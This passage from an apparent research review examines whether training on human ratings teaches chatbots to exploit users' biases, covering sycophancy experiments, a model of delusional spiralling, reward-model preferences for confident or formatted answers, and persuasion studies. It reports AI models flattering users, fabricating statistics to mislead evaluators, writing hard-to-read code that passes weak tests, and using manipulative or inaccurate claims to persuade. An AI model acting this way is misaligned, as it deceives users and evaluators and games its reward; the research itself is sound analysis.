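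In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers gave GPT-4o hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing replies compared with the disapproving ones. Participants gave all these ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

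| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who were told they were right also had more trust in the adviser's competence and integrity. In their messages to the other person, 50% of participants who had received agreeing replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproving ones.

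In the experiments, the chatbot's agreement increased participants' ratings and their wish to come back, and it also changed their judgment about a decision that mattered to them. A company that optimized for either ratings or users' wish to return would have a reason to keep its chatbot agreeing with them.

However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of agreement because it is between a chatbot that always approves and one that always disapproves. Some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot, which may have made participants doubt themselves and then annoyed them into giving lower ratings. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as agreement. A chatbot that disagreed tactfully might lose far less approval. The third experiment used real conflicts, but it measured participants' intentions right after the chat, not whether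 they apologized later.

A warm tone by itself had no detectable effect on whether participants felt they were right. So if training chatbots for warmth harms people's judgment, it's probably because the training also makes the chatbots agree with people more.

### Could a rational user be misled too?

People who change their minds after hearing advice aren't necessarily showing a bias, since advice is evidence. Participants could not have known that the chatbot's verdict was fixed before they described their conflict. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, develop this point into an objection to the fourth step by asking whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead someone who reasons perfectly.

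Their subject is delusional spiralling, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people convinced of outlandish ideas. A support group, the Human Line Project, had documented almost 300 such cases. In the model, a user wants to know whether some claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. The claim is in fact true, but the user starts out 50% sure. Each round of the conversation has four stages:

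1. The user states an opinion. The more she believes a view, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false view.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks at random and reports honestly. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up.
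4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations with a bot that is sycophantic in a share π of rounds and impartial in the rest. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. The rate rose with π and reached one half when the bot was always sycophantic. In that case the bot's reports contain no information about the truth, so the user ends up convinced of whichever view she happened to favour early on.

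Stopping the bot from inventing facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the bot could still choose which true fact to report. Suppose it has two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true view, and always reports the one that best supports the user's opinion. If the user states the false view, she hears a misleading fact whenever at least one of the two supports that view, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she states the true view, she hears a misleading fact only when both point the wrong way, which happens 16% of the time.

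At first she states each view equally often, so 40% of the facts she hears are misleading, the same as with an impartial bot. But each fact changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. Once she has heard three more misleading facts than accurate ones, she is 77% sure of the false view and states it more often. Now 53% of the facts she hears are misleading, so the conversation tends to push her further from the truth. If the gap reached twelve, she would be more than 99% sure of the false view.

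Warning users also helped only partly. In another version of the model, the user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and estimates π during the conversation. She spirals much less often, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, she still spirals more often than with an impartial bot. Above that range, she notices the sycophancy and stops trusting the bot. Mild sycophancy can therefore mislead an alert user more than blatant sycophancy. If the bot also states only true facts, its slant is even harder for her to detect.

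The model shows that agreement can cause serious harm even when the user has no cognitive bias. The unwarned user reasons correctly from a wrong assumption about her source. This weakens any argument that treats a user's false belief as proof that a chatbot exploited a bias. It doesn't affect the first step, because the model assumes the bot is sycophantic and doesn't explain why raters reward sycophancy.

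The model also doesn't show how real people come to be misled. One result from Cheng and colleagues suggests that reasoning about evidence isn't the whole explanation. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, yet it influenced their judgment about as much as a reply they attributed to a person. An ideal reasoner would give less weight to a less trusted source. The experiment could have missed a small difference in influence, though.

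A sharper test would be to tell participants before the chat that the bot is instructed to take their side whatever they say. Its approval would then be no evidence about who was right, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it. If the approval still made participants feel more justified, that would suggest a bias.

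## Authority and confidence

People judge an answer partly by how expert it sounds. An authority cue is a feature of a text that suggests expertise, such as an assertive tone, technical vocabulary, citations, or length combined with headings and lists. These cues matter most when users can't check an answer themselves, which is often why they asked a chatbot.

### Sounding expert and being expert

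Trusting experts is usually sensible. A patient who follows a cardiologist's advice without reading the research is reasonably treating the cardiologist's training as evidence. Authority cues are also evidence if well-informed sources display them more often than others do. They exploit a bias when they raise trust by more than that evidence justifies. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example: an answer that cites volume 4 of a book called "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy" as proof that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

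Optimization can turn a user's sensible habit into a bias. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers contain citations, and that 80% of those are right, compared with 60% of the rest. Users are then right to trust the cited answers more. If training on their ratings leads the chatbot to add citations to every answer without making it more accurate, only 70% of cited answers will be right, and users who still expect 80% will trust them too much.

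### Assertive answers and hedged answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects how well raters spot mistakes. They had chatbots write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. One group of crowdworkers scored the responses for overall quality, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

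Crowdworkers missed factual errors in all types of response, but they missed more in assertive ones. They reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious responses, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, but that wouldn't explain why the crowdworkers misjudged the errors. The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers who determined the "true" error rates knew the hypothesis.

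Complex language, such as long words and technical terms, didn't make crowdworkers trust a response's facts more than they should have. They reported about as many factual errors in complex responses as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. However, complex responses did tend to get higher quality scores.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared how often raters' chosen and rejected responses expressed certainty or doubt. The researchers had expected raters to favour certainty, but found only that they disfavoured doubt. A chatbot trained on such choices would gain from deleting "I'm not sure", even where it had good reason to be unsure, but would gain little from adding "undoubtedly".

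### Do citations win votes?

Search Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 of these votes. A one-unit lead in citations, on the study's normalized scale, raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, and an equivalent lead in length raised it to 58%.

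For about 800 conversations, the team also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Users seem to have responded to the presence of citations without opening many of them. But the analysis is only correlational, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in some other way.

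*SciArena* (2025) describes a website similar to Search Arena where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions. These voters seem more discerning. They preferred citations that were relevant and supported the claim, and length influenced them less, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33 for Search Arena.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, made by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. After adjusting for length, unique content and which models had written the answers, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer whose sources were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, annotators with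 doctoral-level training also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

Some results for experts are less reassuring. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that citation count was almost decisive in votes between literature reviews when one had clearly more citations than the other. Citation count is a fairer sign of quality in a literature review than in an answer to a simple question, because a review is supposed to cover the literature. But voters also favoured reviews that mentioned many works only briefly, and reviews that discussed fewer, more important works in depth often lost.

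### What reward models inherit

Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to create controlled pairs, and found that reward models and people agreed most about lists. Both tended to prefer them, and they disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs. Human annotators had shown the same preference in the training data, where they chose the response with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it. The reward models therefore seem to have learned this preference from people.

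The case that chatbots exploit a bias in their users is weaker for vague answers, which touch on many aspects of a question without saying anything specific. As with jargon, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features in the study, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. A chatbot trained on these rewards could become vaguer even though its users preferred specific answers.

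Zhou and colleagues tested a wider range of cues with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They took pairs of responses in which people had preferred one, added a cue to the worse response and removed it from the better one. Another model then checked that the better response was still better. The researchers measured how often a reward model that had originally picked the better response switched to the worse one. These are the results for seven reward models:

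| Cue added to the worse response | Average share of correct verdicts that flipped | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attractive formatting | 36% | 20–50% |
| Greater length | 25% | 13–38% |
| Specific details, such as numbers and technical terms | 19% | 8–38% |
| Assertive tone | 18% | 6–28% |
| Citations or references to authorities | 8% | 4–12% |

Formatting flipped more than four times as many verdicts as citations did. The comparison is rough because cue sizes have no common unit, and a full set of headings may be a bigger change than one reference. Rewriting can also flip some close verdicts by chance. Still, citations had the smallest effect in all seven models, so they may offer a chatbot less reward than their prominence in discussions of authority suggests. In Hou and colleagues' study, one judge that its developers had trained specifically as a reward model was 12.8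 points less likely to choose an answer that led by one standard deviation in citations.

Expressing doubt can greatly lower a statement's reward score. A reward model tested in *Relying on the Unreliable* gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements expressing certainty 0.82, and statements expressing doubt −1.86. If the usual formula for converting scores into preferences applies, a typical plain statement would be preferred to a typical statement expressing doubt more than 99 times in 100.

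That penalty applies even when hedging is warranted, so reward models can favor confident mistakes. A reward model should prefer a wrong answer that admits uncertainty to the same answer stated as fact, but every model tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) did the opposite. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses and found that reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the response was poor.

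General-purpose models used as judges can have the same problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had a Llama 3 model compare answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to its answers.

### Confidence after RLHF

If these rewards shape behaviour, chatbots should express less doubt after RLHF, and there is some evidence that they do. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models and models trained only to follow instructions did the reverse. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. They call this result preliminary, since the two models differed in much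 more than their final training. A stronger test would be to train the same model twice, once with the penalty on doubt and once without it.

### An experiment on misleading evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained open models with 7 billion parameters, small even then, on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

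The team trained the reading model with two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes on Chatbot Arena. The programming reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this as a substitute for human approval because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

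| Result | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. They used the full three minutes on reading answers both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

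Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or supported its choice with irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it was more consistent and better at inventing evidence. In one clear use of an authority cue, it defended a wrong answer about scientific publishing with fabricated statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason to agree.

The programs also misled people by being hard to read, which doesn't depend on deference to authority. After RLHF, incorrect programs had a more tangled structure, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3%, but its clear layout helped the evaluators find the mistake.

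### Problems with the experiment

Later work has weakened these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code drastically shortened the reading passages. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward barely depended on whether it did, so it could mainly learn to sound right.

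The critics then rebuilt the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again shortened the passage for the model and hid it from the reward model, the model learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the failure to improve, while the older model or the lack of reasoning may explain the slight drop in accuracy in the original experiment.

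They also found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. It limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to read. They did not rerun the programming experiment.

Wen told the critics that hiding the passage from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. The critics reply that those judges had other help and that the original paper never mentions this choice.

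Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the corrected model would still mislead evaluators. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, even though they had the full passage. But the experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It is better evidence of what happens when convincing wrong answers earn the same reward as correct ones. Many users can't tell the two apart when they rate an answer about a rash or a tax rule. The critics accept that training on users' feedback can reward misleading answers, and they distinguish it from training on the judgments of paid annotators.

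### Deference or lack of time?

An authority cue may increase approval for reasons other than deference. The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had three minutes, so relying on a quotation may have been the best use of their time. Evaluators may likewise prefer long, well-formatted answers because they look thorough at a glance or are easier to scan, whether or not they sound expert.

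Several findings fit this explanation. In SciArena, researchers who could open the sources didn't favour answers simply for having more citations. In Search Arena, the effect of length was less than half as large for simple factual questions, so users may prefer longer answers partly because some questions need them. The sources users favoured also fit poorly with deference. With the number of citations held constant, answers did slightly better if they cited technical forums, community blogs or social media, and slightly worse if they cited Wikipedia.

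Hosking and colleagues' results on tone are harder to explain by lack of time, because an assertive sentence takes no longer to check than a cautious one. But a confident tone may lead raters to think that checking is unnecessary, in which case deference and limited attention would both contribute. The reward models' preferences can't settle the question either. Although the models aren't subject to time pressure, their preferences may reflect hurried raters, deferential raters or errors in the models' own training.

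An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the cue and the available time independently. Researchers would write four versions of the same wrong answer: a plain one, one with a citation that doesn't support the claim, one with neutral padding of the same length as the citation, and one with headings and lists. Some raters would have one minute, while others would have unlimited time, working links, and a bonus for correct verdicts.

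If lack of time explains the effect, the citation should lose its advantage when raters have time to read the source and do so. If raters defer to authority, some of the advantage should remain even after they see that the source doesn't support the claim. Comparing the citation with padding would show whether it has an effect beyond added length. Another group could be told beforehand that a program had attached the citations at random. Any effect that remained in that group would be a bias.

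The researchers could then train one chatbot on the hurried votes and another on the unhurried ones, much as Agan and colleagues did with film rankings. If only the first chatbot learned to add empty citations, giving raters more time would solve much of the problem, but if both did, developers would need a different reward.

### Rewards that check the answer

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers directly on both tasks, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the original questions. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted increased much less than it had with the original rewards. The new reward didn't depend on persuading people, but it also ignored how well answers were explained. As a result, the reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

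Such a reward is only as reliable as its check. The original programming reward was also automatic, but it used only two easy tests per problem, and the model learned to write programs that passed easy tests.

Checking answers can also encourage overconfidence. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, and any guess that might be right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses *c* points instead, answering scores higher on average only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, the chatbot should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

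Most requests people make to chatbots have no answer key. Only 19.3% of the prompts in Search Arena were simple requests for facts, and the rest included requests for analysis, recommendations and guidance. Deciding whether to accept a job offer or how to word a difficult letter takes judgment, so developers still rely on human ratings, or on models that predict them, to score the answers. Even a factual answer usually comes with an explanation that an automatic check doesn't grade. If a company adds a reward for thumbs-up clicks, the chatbot can still earn more reward by making that explanation sound more certain than it should.

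## Social proof, anchoring, framing and scarcity

Researchers make three different claims about language models and social proof, anchoring, framing or scarcity. The first is that a bias affects a model's own judgment, as when an irrelevant number pulls its estimate upwards. The second is that a model can use a bias to persuade someone when researchers tell it to. The third and strongest is learned exploitation, in which a model uses a cue that triggers a bias, without being asked to, after that cue has earned reward in training.

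Evidence that a chatbot is susceptible to a bias such as anchoring does little to show that it can exploit that bias in people. Evidence that it can do so on request does little to show that optimization will lead it to do so without being asked. Most published results concern models' own judgments or persuasion on request. The few training experiments mostly use other language models as the audience.

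### Anchoring in models' own estimates

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) repeated a classic anchoring test on six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. He told each model that a roulette wheel had landed on 10 or 65, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries is larger or smaller than that number, and then asked for a best guess. He calculated the probability of each answer from 0% to 100% and used these probabilities to compute the model's average answer. The higher number usually raised that average, including on other questions and with other pairs of numbers, but the size of the effect varied widely between models.

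Anchoring in language models affects chatbot users only indirectly. If a number in a response can sway an AI judge during training, the chatbot may learn to exploit the judge's bias, whether or not people share it. Valencia-Clavijo mentions automated evaluation as a possible weak point, but the experiment did not test an AI judge, and the six models it used are all far smaller than current chatbots.

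### Persuasion on request

Models readily use some of these cues when asked to change a person's mind. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) examined 517 persuasive responses on topics such as the death penalty, abortion and climate change. The prompts asked for either emotional or rational arguments. Four researchers read every response and counted a cue as present if at least three saw it. Social proof appeared in 59% of responses, authority in 45.6%, scarcity in 8.3% and reciprocity (making people feel they owe something in return) in 1.9%.

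The figure for scarcity may be low because debates on topics such as the death penalty don't involve anything that could run out. The researchers did not judge whether appeals were justified, so the high figure for social proof includes reasonable ones, such as a statement that most climate scientists agree on the causes of warming. The figures also don't measure how often a chatbot mentions popularity when a user just asks a question.

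In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied anchoring by language models that were instructed to use it. Two copies of a model bargained over 161 items from an online marketplace. In some negotiations, the researchers told the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored each deal from the seller's side, with 1 for the target price and 0 for a price they defined as the lowest acceptable. The instruction raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.98 for GPT-4o and from 0.15 to 0.78 for Llama 3.

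In this experiment, the bias also affected the judgment of the models acting as buyers. Warning them about the tactic helped only partly, and with GPT-4o the seller still scored 0.92. Longer reasoning gave some protection. When the buyer was QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, the high opening price lowered its score by 0.26 points, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5.

### A hidden goal without instructions to manipulate

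Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested what a model does when it has a persuasive goal but no instructions to use tricks. In nine experiments by Google DeepMind, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, the model had instructions to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

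Another language model then searched the conversations about policy for eight cues, including pressure to conform and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for such cues and in 8.8% when the instructions gave only the goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparagement of other groups.

The 8.8% shows that a model can produce manipulative cues without being asked to, but its assigned task was still to change the person's mind. The experiments included neither a condition in which Gemini simply answered questions nor a version of the model from before reinforcement learning.

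Using more cues did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The instruction to manipulate did make the model more persuasive on one measure of belief in finance and one in health. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. Such appeals may put people off, or the model may use them when someone is already resisting. If they do put people off, training for persuasion would make these appeals rarer.

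### Which tactics does training for persuasion select?

If researchers reward a model for changing minds and leave the method open, they can see which cues become more common. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, came close to this. They trained three small open models to convince a listener, also a language model, of false facts, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris and not Munich. The persuader wrote messages with each of eleven psychological strategies, and training made it favour messages that had worked over those that had failed. The researchers then removed the instructions about strategy and had GPT-4o classify the main strategy in 1,919 new messages from each model. These are the shares before and after training, calculated from the study's counts because some of its printed percentages are wrong:

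| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | 3.2% → 3.9% | 9.3% → 13.2% | 11.9% → 17.9% |
| Fluent wording that is easy to take in | 1.7% → 3.1% | 8.4% → 9.3% | 12.6% → 14.5% |
| Conformity (social proof) | 1.1% → 0.7% | 0.9% → 1.9% | 0.6% → 2.8% |
| Scarcity | 0.4% → 1.1% | 0.5% → 1.0% | 0.4% → 0.2% |
| Flattery | 11.1% → 10.8% | 26.1% → 24.2% | 29.5% → 17.9% |

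Framing and fluent wording became more common in all three models, while scarcity and conformity stayed rare. Before training, when the researchers told Llama to use scarcity, 41.6% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 29.0% without any strategy. No other strategy did better with that model, yet only about one in ninety of its messages relied on scarcity after training. This fits the reweighting formula, in which a cue that starts out rare can become several times more common and still be rare after one round.

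The training itself achieved little, however. Without instructions about strategy, the success rate rose by less than two percentage points for Llama and Falcon and fell from 44.4% to 40.8% for Qwen. The results may also be weak evidence about how people respond, because the listeners were language models. Flattery did badly, for example, but language models have no vanity to appeal to.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded a small Llama model for moving another model's opinion towards a claim on a seven-point scale, without prescribing any strategies. Over three rounds of conversation, the average shift rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and the trained model was also more persuasive with listeners not used in training. Across the smaller and larger models in the study, the most common strategies were evidence, credibility and impact.

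Evidence here includes anything that sounds like evidence. In a published example about smartphones for children under 16, the untrained model referred vaguely to "evidence-based measures", while one trained version cited two studies by name. The reward depended only on the listener's opinion, so training did not check whether those studies existed or supported the point.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on the choices of simulated customers and voters. For each of 1,024 electronics products, a model wrote two sales pitches and 20 simulated customers chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the winner. The researchers specified no tactic and instructed the model to be truthful. People also preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

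El and Zou checked the pitches for false claims but not for bias cues. The share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama and from 0.91% to 1.43% for a Qwen model trained with a simpler method. The Qwen model's win rate improved by only 0.08 percentage points, so the extra false claims can't have helped it much. Llama's pitches may have appealed to people because they conveyed urgency or claimed the product was popular, or because they were better written.

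The election experiment is clearer evidence that training can change how a message frames its subject. With training, populist rhetoric, such as describing opponents' policies as an assault on the constitution, rose from 26.7% to 30.0% of Qwen's campaign messages and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. Nobody had asked the models for this rhetoric, and the trained models won more votes. But the voters were simulated, and El and Zou did not repeat the election experiment with people.

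### Facts or bias cues in political persuasion?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used real people's changes of opinion as the reward. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This is best-of-*N* selection, but each conversation also followed one of eight set strategies, which limited the range of replies to choose from.

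The selection made open Llama models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive; a typical conversation moved opinions by about 9 points. It also added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

Comparing the eight strategies also suggests that information matters more than psychological technique. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Moral reframing, which bases an argument on the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, both did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

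Facts therefore probably explain much of why some strategies were more persuasive than others. They may explain less of the reward model's effect. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, so the reward model's 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32-point gain, or 15%. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing strategies. The rest of the gain could come from better-chosen facts, clearer wording or bias cues, but the main analysis counted only claims, so it can't distinguish between these. The categories also overlap, since "seven in ten voters support this" is both a checkable claim and an appeal to social proof.

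Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. In one experiment, when researchers instructed the models to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to make up information led to more false claims without making it more persuasive.

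People can be persuaded by a long list of partly false claims without a cognitive bias being involved, especially when they can't easily check the claims. Participants talked to the chatbot for nine minutes on average and had little chance to check what it told them.

Ordinary tuning may also make models more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, whose details are not public. But they had told both versions to persuade, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer one tries harder to persuade people who only want an answer.

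### Summaries that change the tone

The best evidence of unrequested framing comes from summaries. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the labels differed in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94% of cases, the summary matched the opening of the source noticeably better than the middle. Readers who rely on such a summary might judge a product differently than if they had read the original.

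The most common change in the product reviews was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6 to 7% of cases for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. If the models had learned to exploit framing, the changes should instead lean in a direction that earns reward, such as towards summaries that sound more enthusiastic than the reviews, which would benefit a shop. In the news interviews, negative sources often became neutral and neutral ones often became negative. Reversals from positive to negative or the other way round never exceeded 2.2%.

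Accident is a better explanation for this pattern. A short summary loses some of the original's expressive detail, and a small change can push a text near the border between two labels from one to the other. In one example, a customer lists many things to love about a tablet and then explains why they are returning it. The classifier labelled the review neutral and its summary negative, although the summary had arguably kept the main point. Raters may also prefer a measured tone, in which case training could have contributed, but it is hard to see how toning down an enthusiastic review would exploit anyone's bias.

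The focus on openings could also be innocent, since reviewers often begin with their verdict. The measure also gave an odd result when Alessa and colleagues told one model not to leave out any part of a review. Its summaries covered the whole text better, but the share counted as favouring the opening rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. They tested small or older models, did not compare versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not measure readers' decisions.

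### Which of these cues could ratings or sales teach?

A chatbot can learn to use a cue if its answers already vary in using it, the cue fits within the rewarded text, and it influences people before they give feedback. Framing easily meets these conditions. Almost any answer about a risk has a frame, and a model's drafts will vary between "most people recover within a month" and "some people are still ill after a month". If worried users give the first version more thumbs-ups, training will favour it, and fact-checking won't find an error because both sentences are true. None of these studies measured whether people's ratings favour one frame when the facts are the same.

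Social proof also fits into a single sentence, and models use it freely when they try to persuade. People could give higher ratings to answers that use it when they want reassurance about a choice, such as which phone plan to buy. They would have less reason to do so when they ask how vaccines work, since the popularity of a choice is irrelevant to that question.

Whether a chatbot learns to use scarcity depends largely on the product. In ordinary answers nothing is running out, so training has almost no examples to reward, and a user who feels rushed may click thumbs-down. A shopping chatbot, however, imitates sales pages that are full of low-stock messages. If the company rewards completed purchases, the chatbot can be rewarded for a message like "only two left" before the customer has time to regret buying. Reducing the reward when goods are returned would weaken this incentive.

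Anchoring does little to raise ratings because it changes what people think a thing is worth without necessarily making them like the answer more. In the price negotiations, Takenami and colleagues had the buyers fill in a satisfaction questionnaire designed for people. Although the high opening price made the deals much worse for buyers, their satisfaction with the outcome changed by between −0.04 and +0.05 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the model. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 without anchoring and settled for $2,150. With anchoring, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450, and the buyer was more satisfied with the process despite paying $300 more.

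The researchers suggest that buyers enjoy having won a concession. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the concession was $400 without anchoring and $300 with it. The buyers were also language models, though Takenami and colleagues note that people's satisfaction with a negotiation can diverge from the price they get, too.

The reweighting formula shows how much the choice of reward could matter. Suppose a seller opens high in 20% of negotiations and β = 4. If the reward gap is GPT-4o's gain of 0.37 on the price score, the share of high openings rises to 52%. If the reward is buyers' satisfaction instead, the share ends up between 18% and 23%, even if each point on the questionnaire counts as a full point of reward.

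One training experiment supports the prediction about prices. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a buyer trained on the outcomes of its deals learned to open with a very low offer and then raise it in small steps. In the published example, the buyer could spend up to $56 on an item that had cost the seller $23.24. The seller rejected $25 and asked for $35, then accepted the buyer's offer of $30, so the buyer kept $26 of the $32.76 between its limit and the seller's cost. The tactic takes several turns, so a company that rated each reply separately would be unlikely to teach it.

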